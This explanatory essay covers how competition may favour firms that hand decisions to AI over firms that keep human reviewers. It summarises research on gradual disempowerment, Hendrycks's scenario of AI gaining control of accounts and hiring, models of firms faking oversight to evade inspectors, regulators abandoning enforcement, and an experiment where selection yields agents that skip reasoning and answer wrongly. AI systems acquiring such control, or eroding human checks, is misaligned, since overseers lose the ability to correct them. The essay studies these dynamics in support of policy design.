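# Policies that change which firms survive, as a check on competitive delegation to AI

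## Why competition may spread AI delegation whatever managers decide

Companies now use artificial intelligence (AI) for work and decisions that staff used to handle, such as screening job applicants, setting prices or answering customers. Some policy proposals aim to keep people in charge of the more important decisions by changing which companies prosper. A law, a tax or a purchasing rule can make human checking cheaper to keep or more expensive to drop, so that firms with human checkers don't lose business to firms without them. The case for this approach rests on the claim that competition may fill a market with firms that hand everything to AI, even if most managers would rather not.

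Suppose two firms arrange freight, using the same AI system to pick carriers and agree prices. Both charge $100 a job and spend $80 on everything except checking the AI's choices. The first firm also spends $10 a job on people who review those choices and can overrule them, so it earns $10 a job while the second earns $20. Suppose each firm puts its profit into expansion, and the first grows by 10 percent a year and the second by 20. Starting from equal size, the second has about 70 percent of their combined business after ten years and about 85 percent after twenty, even though nobody at the first firm has changed their mind about checking. If the second firm then cuts its price to $88 and the first matches it, the first loses $2 on every job and eventually closes.

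The example assumes that checking earns the firm nothing. If reviewers catch mistakes that would have cost the firm more than $10 a job, firms that check have the advantage, and competition spreads checking. So the claim applies only where human review costs a firm more than it brings in. There may be a lot of such work, because many of the people an AI's mistake can hurt are not the firm's customers.

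Delegation means letting an AI system make decisions or do work that people in an organisation used to handle. Selection is a change in a population of firms that happens because some grow and others shrink or close, whatever their managers intend. The fitness of a type of firm is how fast its market share grows compared with its competitors, and in that narrow sense the second freight firm is fitter. A fitness-altering intervention is a rule, tax, purchase or label that changes how fast firms that delegate grow relative to firms that keep human oversight.

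Human oversight is real when the reviewer has the time, information and authority to change the outcome. A person who signs or sits in the room to satisfy a rule, without affecting the outcome, provides only nominal oversight. A signature might cost the freight firm fifty cents a job instead of $10 for a real review, so competition also pushes firms that keep their reviewers to give them less and less time.

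### Where the argument comes from

The general argument is much older than AI. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, asked how economists could predict the behaviour of firms that cannot themselves know which choice will be most profitable. His answer was that firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever the reasoning behind their choices. In his example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road it is can predict where cars will still be moving the next day, though no traveller could. Moving the petrol to another road would change the pattern of traffic even if every driver kept to the same route.

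In another of Alchian's examples, wages rise and every businessman truthfully tells a survey that he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that happened to use less labour per unit of capital now have lower costs than their competitors and survive more often, so the average surviving firm uses less labour than before. Cheap AI should have much the same effect, because it makes employing people more expensive relative to using AI.

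Selection can work only if something in a firm persists. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued that what persists is a firm's routines, the settled ways in which it hires, sets prices and checks its work. Having a person check an AI's output is one such routine, and a firm that expands takes its routines with it. Routines also spread by copying. Alchian argued that imitation plays the role among firms that heredity plays in biology, because managers copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, partly to avoid making a decision they could be blamed for. Delegation can therefore spread much faster than firms go bankrupt.

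Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety applies evolutionary reasoning to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. The individuals here are mainly AI systems, which firms adopt, and their fitness is how widely they propagate. In a scenario that Hendrycks labels hypothetical, people at first check an AI's output carefully. After months or years with nothing to correct, firms drop the checks to save money. Later they hand over vaguer tasks, then bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that hold back lose out to competitors that delegate more. In this scenario, reviewers look most wasteful when the system is working well, even if they are there to catch a rare and very large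 mistake.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect companies that maintain strict human oversight to be at a significant disadvantage against those willing to cede control to AI, possibly becoming unable to compete. They extend the argument to governments and culture, and summarize it as follows: "Those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not."

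They also point out that existing law already favors firms that use AI. An employer of people has to deal with minimum wages, safety standards, social security contributions and income tax, while a firm that uses AI for the same work faces few equivalent costs. Part of the second freight firm's advantage may therefore come from the tax code, and a government that leaves the law unchanged is still favoring one side. Kulveit and colleagues also expect the gap to widen. Once people think a task will soon be automated, they stop training for it, and capable reviewers presumably become harder to find.

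### What advice and pledges can change

According to Alchian, how common a practice becomes depends on the chance that firms try it and the chance that it survives once they do. Advice, ethical codes and voluntary agreements can persuade more firms to start with human reviewers, but they don't change the chance that the practice survives.

Suppose ten freight firms pledge to keep their reviewers and one breaks the pledge. That firm saves $10 a job, which it can spend on lower prices or faster growth, and it can take more business the more faithfully the other nine keep their word. Persuading nine managers in ten therefore does little more than delay the spread of delegation. Hendrycks makes the same point about AI developers, arguing that some may act responsibly but others will take shortcuts to gain an edge. This conclusion is deduced from the difference in costs, not drawn from evidence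 about how past pledges turned out.

The deduction fails if delegation spreads through deliberate choice. Managers may drop human review because they have misjudged how often the AI goes wrong, in which case better information could change their minds. Or they may drop it because a competitor did and the board asked why they hadn't. A pledge could help then, since each firm would keep its reviewers if it trusted the others to do the same. Three firms in a market that newcomers can't easily enter might keep such a pledge for years. Imitation is an intermediate case, because a manager can be persuaded not to copy a rival, but the rival keeps growing either way.

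### Doubts about the argument

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply in detail to Hendrycks. They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but regard these as a bare minimum. An evolutionary process can be more or less Darwinian, depending on whether variations are small or large, whether traits pass only from parent to offspring or also sideways, and above all on whether an intelligent agent does the choosing. AI designs change in large jumps and borrow freely from one another, and people, at least when the two were writing, decided which systems to build and release. Boudry and Friederich think this looks more like dog breeding than evolution in the wild. Breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs, partly by killing aggressive ones or keeping them from reproducing. The two therefore argue that selection by itself gives no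 reason to expect the selfish, power-hungry AI systems that Hendrycks predicts.

The two agree that AI systems that copied themselves and competed without human supervision would be a grave danger. Boudry's later Quillette article, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), calls Darwinian selection a proven mechanism for producing selfish and aggressive creatures that works as well in computers as in living things. They disagree about whether AI development is that kind of process.

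This weakens the claim about firms less than it might seem to. Boudry and Friederich are concerned with the character of AI systems, but the freight example requires only that the AI be cheap, not that it be selfish. They also grant that many forms of market competition satisfy the minimal conditions for selection. Their comparison with dogs even slightly supports the claim about firms. They write that in domesticated evolution "everything depends on the desires of the breeders", and the breeders of freight firms are customers and investors. If those people mostly want low prices and high returns, their choices favor firms without reviewers, whether or not anyone intends that.

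Part of the objection does apply to firms. They plan ahead, copy one another and change in large steps. The more their managers can foresee, the more the outcome depends on what managers and owners decide, and the less on which firms go bankrupt. Unlike animals, managers can also foresee the trap and ask the government for a rule that binds all of them.

Market power is a separate difficulty, and probably a bigger one. In Alchian's account, a firm needs a positive profit to survive, not the highest possible profit, and its position depends on its actual competitors, so it can perform poorly and still survive if they do no better. A firm with a patent, a scarce licence or customers who can't easily leave could pay for human review for decades. The first freight firm was still profitable until the price fell to $88, and that price cut mattered only because a rival had the capacity to serve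 its customers. So selection against oversight should be strong in crowded markets with thin margins, and weak where a few firms are secure.

Even a secure firm may face some pressure from its owners. Kulveit and colleagues expect investors to move capital towards businesses that run on AI, because those can expand more cheaply than businesses that depend on people. If a firm that keeps human review survives but loses market share, its reviewers will oversee a smaller share of the decisions made across the market.

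Individual success stories are weak evidence about whether competition favors firms that delegate to AI, because luck alone can keep some firms going for years. Alchian borrowed an illustration from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off to toss coins and each pair stops when the early winner has lost the lead. At one toss a second, eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs are still playing after ten years. Luck could likewise explain the survival of an old company that still has people check everything, or the rapid growth of one with no reviewers.

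### Why such policies need not wait for an answer

The economist Gary Becker's 1962 article "Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory" offers a way around the dispute. *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018), an essay on the blog Three-Toed Sloth, explains its main idea with onions. Suppose a shopper has a fixed grocery budget of $60, which buys at most 30 bags of onions at $2 a bag, or 20 at $3. A shopper who picks a quantity completely at random between zero and the maximum will buy 15 bags on average at the old price and 10 at the new one. Demand therefore falls when the price rises, even if shoppers don't weigh their options.

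Becker's argument about producers relies on losses instead of budgets. Firms can't lose money forever, so when prices fall, some ways of producing drop out of the market, however the firms' owners make decisions. *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* concedes that this half of the argument is less tidy. Langlois (2009), in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, recalls an older objection from the economist Israel Kirzner, who replied to Becker that the argument had not got rid of rationality, since it still assumed consumers who take prices as given. The objection seems less troubling where a government sets the cost, because a firm owes a tax whether or not it has worked out the best response to it.

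A change in costs pushes delegation to AI in the same direction on either theory. Suppose there is a charge on every freight job that no human has reviewed. Managers who calculate will notice that review has become relatively cheaper, and firms whose managers never calculate will still grow or shrink according to the new costs. Alchian also concluded that an economist can predict the consequences of taxes, higher wages or government policy even if firms don't know their own costs and revenues.

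The two theories still differ about what has to exist beforehand. Selection can only expand types of firm that already exist. If every freight firm has dismissed its reviewers, the charge can't favour firms with human review until someone tries it again. This is one case where advice and pledges might be useful.

If firms without reviewers take over an industry, that doesn't prove the reviewers were useless, because a market outcome isn't necessarily a good one. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer (2013) argue in *The economic consequences of homo economicus* that Becker's reasoning supports the claim that markets are orderly, but not the claim that their results are optimal.

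Kulveit and colleagues propose rules that require human oversight of critical decisions, limits on what AI systems may own or do, and progressive taxes on AI revenue that would partly subsidise human participation. They also propose cultural norms against AI that is too autonomous. They aren't very hopeful about any of these measures. The more value a rule sacrifices, the more a firm gains by evading it, and a country that adopts the rule alone may fall behind the others. The second worry concerns a rule's reach, the share of actual competitors to whom it applies. They also warn that a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to keep its citizens represented. They expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, though perhaps important ones.

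Five instruments could change the relative growth of the two kinds of firm:

- A mandate is a legal duty on every covered firm to keep a human in a decision or task.
- An automation tax is a charge per automated task or per unit of AI use, for instance per token (the unit of text in which AI companies meter and bill language models), and differs from a tax on profits.
- A purchasing rule makes human decision-making a condition of selling to the government or another large buyer.
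- A label for human-made work lets customers who prefer such work find it and pay more for it.
- Reserved work creates a protected niche, a market or job in which the law or the customers accept only human work.

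## When a rule reverses the advantage, and how evasion undoes it

Each of the five instruments gives firms a reason to settle for nominal oversight. Once operating without reviewers becomes expensive, a firm can pay someone to sign everything and hope that no inspector looks closely. A rule can therefore heavily penalize firms that openly delegate to AI and still leave firms with real reviewers at a disadvantage to those that only pretend to review.

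### Three kinds of firm

Suppose every firm in a market would grow at the same rate, g, if it had no reviewers and faced no rule. All costs below are in percentage points of annual growth, so a cost of 6 lowers growth from 10 percent to 4 percent.

- A firm with real oversight pays c for its reviewers and grows at g − c.
- An open delegator, meaning a firm that delegates fully and doesn't hide it, pays a charge t and grows at g − t. The charge could be a tax on each automated task, the loss of government contracts or the fine for openly ignoring a mandate.
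- A firm with nominal oversight pays e for the signature and risks a fine F. If p is the chance that inspectors catch it in a given year and make the fine stick, it grows on average at g − e − pF.

Firms with real oversight grow fastest only if c is smaller than both t and e + pF. The second condition requires the detection rate p to exceed (c − e)/F. The baseline growth rate g drops out, so this threshold is the same in a booming industry and a shrinking one. It assumes every competitor faces the rule, since a rival abroad that pays no charge still grows at g.

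Let c = 6, t = 8, e = 1 and F = 50. These numbers are illustrative and don't describe any actual industry.

| Type of firm | No rule | Rule, p = 4% | Rule, p = 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open delegation | g | g − 8 | g − 8 |
| Real oversight | g − 6 | g − 6 | g − 6 |
| Nominal oversight | g − 1 | g − 3 | g − 8 |

With no rule, firms that delegate openly gain 6 points a year on firms with real oversight, and no firm has a reason to fake oversight. An 8-point charge on open delegation would put real overseers 2 points ahead if every firm were honest. But firms can avoid the charge by faking oversight, which costs them 1 point a year plus a 50-point fine if they are caught. If inspectors catch only 4 percent of fakers a year, the expected fine is 2 points, and fakers beat real overseers by 3. At 14 percent, the expected fine is 7 points, and real overseers lead by 2. The advantage switches at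 a catch rate of 10 percent, which is (6 − 1)/50.

That threshold doesn't depend on the charge t. If a government saw reviewers disappearing and raised the charge from 8 to 20, nominal overseers would still be 3 points ahead of real ones at p = 4 percent. The increase would only give open delegators a stronger reason to start pretending to oversee.

Doubling the fine to 100 points would lower the threshold to 5 percent, but fines can't rise without limit, because a fine of 50 already takes half of a firm's size and a firm can't pay more than it owns. With the fine at 50, reducing the cost of real review to c = 4 would lower the threshold to 6 percent. Making pretence more expensive would also lower it, for example by requiring reviewers to record their reasons for each decision, although a firm could have an AI write the reasons.

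Inspectors can also fine real overseers by mistake, because a careful reviewer who agrees with a good AI system 99 times in 100 leaves much the same records as someone who signs without reading. If this happens with probability w, the condition becomes p − w > (c − e)/F. Suppose inspectors catch 14 percent of nominal overseers and wrongly fine 5 percent of real ones. Real overseers then grow at g − 8.5 and nominal ones at g − 8, so the rule fails at a detection rate that looked high enough.

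*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a similar threshold to Indian data protection law. In its worked example, a company spends 10 crore rupees a year to comply (a crore is ten million). A company that doesn't comply risks a fine of 250 crore and another 100 crore in lost reputation. At a 15 percent chance of punishment, cheating costs 52.5 crore on average, and complying is cheaper whenever the chance is above 2.9 percent. This threshold is lower than the 10 percent in the example above because the possible loss is 35 times what the company saves by cheating, rather than 10 times. The paper concludes that the fines are already large enough and that compliance depends on the regulator's capacity to detect violations.

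The 15 percent in that example is the chance that a data breach happens multiplied by the chance that the regulator detects and punishes it. Rules on human review may often work the same way, since a regulator might look at the reviewers only after something goes wrong. If a firm has a one-in-five chance each year of a mistake that attracts attention, and the regulator then has a one-in-five chance of proving that nobody really reviewed the decision, p is 4 percent. Better AI would lower p further by making such mistakes rarer.

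### Slow growth and fast copying

The ratio between two types' market shares grows at the difference between their growth rates. With a 3-point gap, the ratio doubles in about 23 years (0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 0.03). With no rule, the gap is 6 points and doubling takes just under 12 years. At p = 14 percent, real oversight has a 2-point lead and doubling takes about 35 years.

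Few rules stay the same for that long, and AI systems don't. When the gaps are this small, copying and new entry matter more than the slow growth of existing firms. For instance, if a tenth of real overseers switch to signing each year, the number of real overseers halves in under seven years. Founders can also choose whichever type of firm looks best without dismissing anybody.

Copying may favour nominal overseers more than the averages suggest, because the fine is rare and large. Even at p = 14 percent, about 47 percent of them go five years without a fine, and in those years they grow 5 points faster than real overseers. A manager who copies the fastest-growing firm nearby will probably copy one of these unfined firms, even though nominal oversight loses on average. Regulators could counter this by publicising fines or by imposing smaller fines more often.

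In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players were more likely to choose the unsafe option just after a rival had chosen it, while differences in the maximum risk of disaster had no clear effect. A laboratory game is very different from how firms make decisions, but the result fits the idea that delegation to AI can spread by imitation even when the risk to the firm is considerable.

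### How fakes ruin a label

A label for human-made work rewards firms instead of charging them. Suppose buyers will pay a premium that adds m = 8 points to a firm's growth for goods that people made, and using human work still lowers growth by 6 points. Buyers can't tell fakes from genuine goods, but they know roughly what fraction q of labelled goods is fake, so the premium falls to m(1 − q). An honest maker grows at g − 6 + 8(1 − q), and could grow at g by using AI and dropping the label. Honest makers therefore do better with the label only while 8(1 − q) is more than 6, and they leave once more than 25 percent of labelled goods are fake.

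A faker pays 1 for the appearance of human work and, at p = 4 percent, an expected 2 in fines, for a total of 3. Faking is profitable while 8(1 − q) is more than 3, or while q is below 62.5 percent. When q is between 25 and 62.5 percent, honest makers leave while fakers keep arriving.

The market doesn't settle at 62.5 percent either. Every honest maker that leaves raises q, and fakers stay 3 points ahead of honest makers whatever q is, because both collect the same premium. Eventually nearly every labelled product is fake and buyers stop paying extra. A maker whose customers know it personally might survive, but it wouldn't need the label.

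How quickly this happens depends on entry. If 5 percent of labelled goods are fake at the start, the 3-point growth gap alone would take about 60 years to raise that share to 25 percent. In a market of 95 honest makers and 5 fakers, all the same size, 27 more fakers of that size would have the same effect, and they could all enter in one season. With stronger enforcement, at p = 14 percent, a faker's costs equal the whole premium of 8, so faking doesn't pay even when all the other labels are genuine.

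### When sanctions on AI developers help or harm

Researchers have built more elaborate models of AI regulation with evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy others who earn more instead of working out the best strategy. Many of these models come from a group around The Anh Han at Teesside University. They mostly concern developers that skip safety work, not firms that drop reviewers, but both face a similar choice between paying for a precaution and risking a penalty. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) say in their review of the field, *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, that existing models focus largely on winner-takes-all races and neglect the social context. Most employers aren't racing for a single prize, so the exact thresholds in these models probably don't apply to them.

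The basic race comes from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Two developers compete for a large prize. A safe developer takes costly precautions and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one skips them and moves at a higher speed, s. With probability r, a developer that skips precautions throughout has a disaster and loses everything.

If both developers are unsafe, they progress s times as fast but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − r. In a short race, both would do better by being safe when s(1 − r) is less than 1, which means r is above 33 percent if s = 1.5. But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, so copying leads towards safety only when r exceeds 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 percent for the same s.

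When the risk is between 33 and 78 percent, developers choose unsafe work that leaves them all worse off, and sanctions can help. Above 78 percent, they choose safety anyway. Below 33 percent, the extra speed is worth the risk to them, and a sanction that enforces safety lowers their average payoff. That average doesn't count harm to outsiders, so sanctions should be useful over a wider range of risks where an AI's mistakes mainly hurt other people, such as job applicants whom a screening system wrongly rejects.

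The 2019 model also includes monitoring, and an unsafe developer that is caught earns nothing that round. This hardly matters in a short race for a huge prize, because one round's income is tiny compared with the prize. In a long race, where most income arrives round by round, detection becomes decisive, and strict monitoring can discourage risks worth taking. Similarly, in the three-type model, a high p achieves little if F is small compared with what a firm gains by cheating.

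Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, compared punishments with rewards. A safe developer could slow down an unsafe rival or speed up another safe developer, but doing either also slowed its own progress. In the middle range of risk, punishment reduced unsafe behaviour even when it slowed the punisher as much as the target. Where the risk was low, very effective punishment also suppressed fast development that would have left the group better off. Rewards didn't have that side effect, but they were usually less effective in the middle range. Han and colleagues recommend rewards while the risk of a technology is unknown and sanctions once it is clearly high.

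The obvious way to reward human oversight is to subsidize the employment of reviewers. A subsidy helps real overseers compete with open delegators, but nominal overseers will claim it too. If both receive the same amount, c and e fall equally and the detection threshold, (c − e)/F, does not change.

A regulator often can't know in advance how risky a technology is. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) therefore modelled a scheme, in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, that lets developers choose whether to pledge safety and sanctions only those that pledge and then cheat. Developers that break their pledge are the closest thing in the group's race models to nominal overseers. In the middle range of risk, the scheme produced more safety than punishment alone and left developers free to take risks where speed was worthwhile.

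This result favors pledges more than the freight example does, but the simulated pledges work differently. Developers willing to pledge take precautions only if their rival pledges too, so a rival gains no advantage over them by refusing. Freight firms that followed the same policy would dismiss their reviewers as soon as a competitor refused to sign. Someone would also have to detect broken pledges.

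### Regulators that stop checking

A fixed p is a simplification, because regulators have costs of their own. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models regulators who can save money by not enforcing the rules. A developer gains by complying only if the punishment, multiplied by the share of users who adopt AI and the share of regulators who enforce, exceeds the cost of safety. That product corresponds to pF. In the basic version of the model, regulators gain nothing from enforcing the rules, so they stop doing so, however severe the punishment is.

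Alalawi and colleagues then rewarded regulators for catching unsafe developers. In one set of simulations, safety cost developers 0.5 and the punishment was 1.5, so with every user adopting AI, developers gained from safety only while more than a third of regulators enforced. Enforcement cost regulators 0.5 and catching an unsafe developer brought them a net 1.5, so they gained from enforcing only while more than a third of developers were unsafe. Some runs produced an endless cycle in which enforcement made developers safer, regulators stopped enforcing because there were too few offenders to catch, and unsafe development returned. Enforcement by a real inspectorate could decline in the same way if a legislature judged it by the number of fines and cut its budget after a few years with few violations.

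Users who refused AI from badly regulated markets could break the cycle when the cost of enforcement was low, but not when it was 5, more than the 4 that regulators earned when users adopted AI. In a separate model in *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026), regulators also gradually stop acting as their costs rise, although more of them keep acting when they lose more reputation for failing to act.

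*Cutting Corners or Saving Lives?* (Polyak and Zdyrski, 2026) finds the same kind of cycle in a model of the drug industry. The model also includes the cost of inspection to an honest firm, set at k³, where k is an index of red tape. An inspected honest firm receives a subsidy and a cheating firm pays a fine, so more inspection favours honesty only while the subsidy plus the fine exceeds k³. The paper's compliance index fell from 0.85 in 2016 to 0.25 in 2024 as red tape increased. This is weak evidence that red tape caused the fall, because Polyak and Zdyrski fitted eight constants to eight biennial observations of indices whose weights they had chosen themselves. But the point about honest firms also applies to human review, because an inspection that takes up the reviewers' time raises c.

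Escalating fines are unlikely to make up for infrequent inspection, because they grow only when offences are detected. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) shows how such fines work in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating whatever the other does. Cheating saves a player one year in jail, and the rule adds a penalty that grows with the player's past offences. Once the penalty exceeds a year, cheating leaves the player worse off. However, the rule counts every offence, as if detection were perfect. With p at 4 percent, a nominal overseer would wait 25 years on average for its first fine and 50 for its second, so the fines would hardly escalate.

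### When users do the checking

Users, as well as regulators, could inspect developers. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, March 2026) models this as a ten-round game between a user and a developer, in which monitoring reduces the user's payoff. The user gains 4 in each round they adopt a safe system and loses 0.8 in each round they adopt an unsafe one. The developer gains 4 from each adoption, and either loses 0.5 by making the system safe or risks a penalty by not doing so.

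Users can always adopt a system, never adopt it, or follow one of three strategies that involve checking. A tit-for-tat user checks every round and stops using a system after seeing it behave unsafely. A more trusting user starts the same way, but after three safe rounds checks only a quarter of the time. A more distrustful user checks less often only after three unsafe rounds, having already stopped using the system.

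With an expected penalty of 0.1, an unsafe developer earns 3.9 a round from users who always adopt, and a safe developer earns 3.5. The safe developer earns more from such users only if the penalty exceeds the cost of safety, which is the three-type condition with e set to zero. Users who check leave after the first unsafe round, so the unsafe developer's average over ten rounds falls to 0.39.

Bashir and colleagues simulated users and developers who copy successful strategies, with the penalty fixed at 0.1. When each check reduced a user's payoff only slightly, developers became fully safe despite the small penalty. When a check reduced the payoff by 0.5, safety rose and fell in cycles, because users stopped checking once most systems were safe and developers then took advantage. When a check reduced the payoff by 1, checking collapsed, developers became unsafe, and users then abandoned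 the technology.

In another simulation, 100 users and 100 developers learned by trial and error instead of copying. Safety held when checking had a cost of 1 but broke down at 2. When the learners experimented more, 56 percent of developers were still safe at a cost of 2. The cost at which checking fails therefore depends on how users and developers learn, though higher costs made safety harder to sustain in both kinds of simulation.

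Cheap checks could also partly make up for a weak penalty in a market for human-reviewed decisions, if customers could see how long reviewers spent on each case and how often they overruled the AI. But in the model, the users who pay for checks are also the people an unsafe system harms. An employer that buys a CV-screening service has much less reason to pay for checks to protect the applicants it rejects, so that market has to rely more on the regulator's fine.

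## An experiment: AI agents selected by two market rules

The growth rates in the three-type model were invented for illustration. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) instead measured which AI agents survived in a small simulated market. Each agent was a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, with its own instructions.

### How the market worked

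Each run began with 20 agents, all using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a language model receives before any question. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). The researchers switched off the model's separate reasoning mode, so any working an agent did had to appear in its output and counted as tokens.

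An agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. There were two sets of further charges:

- In the accuracy market, a wrong answer brought a fine of 500 and tokens were free.
- In the token market, each output token cost 1 unit and a wrong answer brought no fine.

An agent left the market when its balance fell below zero. Its replacement received an altered copy of the prompt of one of the five survivors with the highest profit per round. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also altered the prompts, following an instruction that didn't mention the payment rule. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, and they never learned how the market paid, how they had scored or that they could go bankrupt.

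The two markets were about equally harsh at the start. An agent broke even in the accuracy market by being right 80 percent of the time, and in the token market by using 100 tokens. The first agents were right 37 percent of the time and used about 310 tokens, so in either market the average agent lost a little over 200 units a round and would go bankrupt in the fifth.

### What survived

Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times, along with a neutral condition that had no payments. The figures are averages over the ten runs.

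| Condition | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens, round 1 | Tokens, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Token market | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The token market did not penalise accuracy, yet by the end nine in ten answers were wrong, fairly clearly because the surviving prompts discouraged reasoning. One began "You are a silent calculator", and another included the instruction "no reasoning, no steps shown, no explanation". Prompts in the accuracy market had gained lines such as "Double-check your calculations".

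In eight of the ten token-market runs, all the final agents descended from just one of the 20 founders. The largest family made up an average of 93 percent of the final agents in the token market, compared with 47 percent in the accuracy market and 32 percent in the neutral condition.

### Why the experiment needed a neutral condition

A language model that rewrites a prompt may tend to add advice about working carefully, which would raise accuracy over the generations even if no agent went bankrupt. To measure this drift, the researchers removed two agents at random in each round of the neutral condition and replaced them with altered copies of randomly chosen agents.

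Accuracy drifted upwards by 29 points. The change wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.117 after adjustment for the number of tests, where p is the probability of a change this large by chance alone). But with only ten runs, a real drift could easily fail to reach significance, and token use also rose. It is therefore safer to compare the markets with the neutral condition than with their own starting points.

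The accuracy market finished 27 points ahead of the neutral condition (p = 0.041), so selection may account for only about half of its 57-point rise. That share is probably an underestimate, because the accuracy market replaced only 0.74 agents a round and its prompts went through less rewriting. The token market finished 57 points behind the neutral condition (p = 0.005), about twice its fall from round 1, which suggests that selection worked against the drift. The accuracy market's higher token use could be due to rewriting alone (p = 0.212).

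An earlier experiment, reported in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), had no such comparison. Agents donated resources to one another, and the better-scoring half of each generation survived. As Pilgrim and colleagues point out, changes in that game might reflect a bias in how new agents wrote their strategies. The agents also knew that the best half would survive, so they could plan for it.

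### Traits that move together

Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between an agent's average token use and its average accuracy was 0.82, so differences in token use account statistically for about two-thirds of the variation in accuracy. The correlation was nearly as strong in the neutral condition, at 0.78, so selection didn't create it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 multiplies large numbers better when it writes out the steps. By bankrupting agents that wrote a lot, the token market also removed most of the accurate ones.

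Biologists call such characteristics correlated traits. The geneticist George Price published an equation in 1970 for how selection changes the average of any trait, and Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the same equation for the training of language models:

change in average trait = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

Here s is how much of the trait a member of the population has, and ω is the factor by which that member's share grows or shrinks. Cov(ω, s) measures selection, and the average E[ω Δs] measures changes during copying. The neutral condition estimates the second term, because removing members at random makes the covariance zero on average.

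Suppose half the agents in a market are careful and right 90 percent of the time, and half are hasty and right 10 percent of the time. Average accuracy is 50 percent. If a token charge cuts the careful agents' share by 40 percent (ω = 0.6) and raises the hasty agents' share by 40 percent (ω = 1.4), average accuracy falls to 34 percent. The covariance between ω and accuracy is −16 points, even though the charge does not depend on errors.

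Soubki and colleagues also trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that each came with another person's suggested answer, and rewarded only correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. When the suggestions were right a quarter of the time or less, it hardly followed the wrong ones. Soubki and colleagues compare this to the silver foxes that the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred only for tameness, which within a few generations also had floppy ears and spotted coats.

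The equation accounts for past changes and doesn't forecast later ones. To learn what else a charge would change, a regulator would have to measure which traits occur together in the systems firms actually use.

### Two inferences about policy

Pilgrim and colleagues tested payment rules, not regulations, so any lessons for policy are inferences. One is that a payment rule can change a population without anyone persuading its members to change. The agents knew nothing about the rule, so they couldn't have responded to it deliberately, but the population still changed as Alchian's argument about firms predicts.

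The experiment can't show how much real markets change in this way, because the researchers built in the conditions for selection. They arranged for the average founder to face bankruptcy within five rounds and for every replacement to copy a profitable survivor. Boudry and Friederich doubt that AI development outside the laboratory meets those conditions, and the experiment can't settle whether they are right.

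The other lesson is that a charge on one trait also affects related traits, so a charge on computation could favor firms whose AI systems check their work less. Under an automation tax charged per token, a firm would also pay when its AI system rechecked an answer or explained a decision to a human reviewer. Firms that cut both would pay less tax, but any reviewers they kept would have less information for judging the system's decisions. A charge per completed task wouldn't have this effect, because the firm would owe the same amount however much checking the system did.

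The danger depends on what errors cost. Suppose a market charged for tokens and fined errors at the experiment's rates. An agent with the accuracy market's final averages would pay 443 for tokens and 30 in expected fines, or 473 a round. One with the token market's final averages would pay 160 and 450, or 610. Both would lose money on an income of 100, but the first agent would lose less as long as a token cost less than about 1.5 units. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest testing a market that prices both token use and accuracy, but they haven't run one.

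A token charge therefore looks most harmful where errors cost the firm little. Reputation can make errors costly without a fine, but low prices can outweigh it. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) simulates a market in which AI workers earn ratings. The model with the largest market share won it by underbidding aggressively, while Gemini 2.5 used 13 percent of its rounds for training to build its reputation.

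The link between tokens and accuracy may also be weaker outside arithmetic. *ELAIPBench* (2025), a test of how well models understand AI research papers, found that self-checking took up about half of the models' reasoning text. Much of this checking restated the question and started again, and the model that wrote the most was the least accurate. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, found no consensus on whether longer reasoning makes models safer. Firms facing a token charge might start by cutting text that didn't help.

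### Other experiments with competing agents

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied imitation instead of bankruptcy. They simulated 512 users whose AI assistants played games that set individual gain against the good of the group. Each user told an assistant to be either collective or selfish, and tended to copy users who earned more. In groups of 64, only 9 to 19 percent of users ended up with collective assistants, depending on the game. Total earnings were 4 to 23 percent of the way from the worst possible total to the best.

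Groups of four did better, reaching 57 to 91 percent. Willis and colleagues think this is because a small group is more likely to consist entirely of collective assistants, and such a group can earn enough for others to imitate it.

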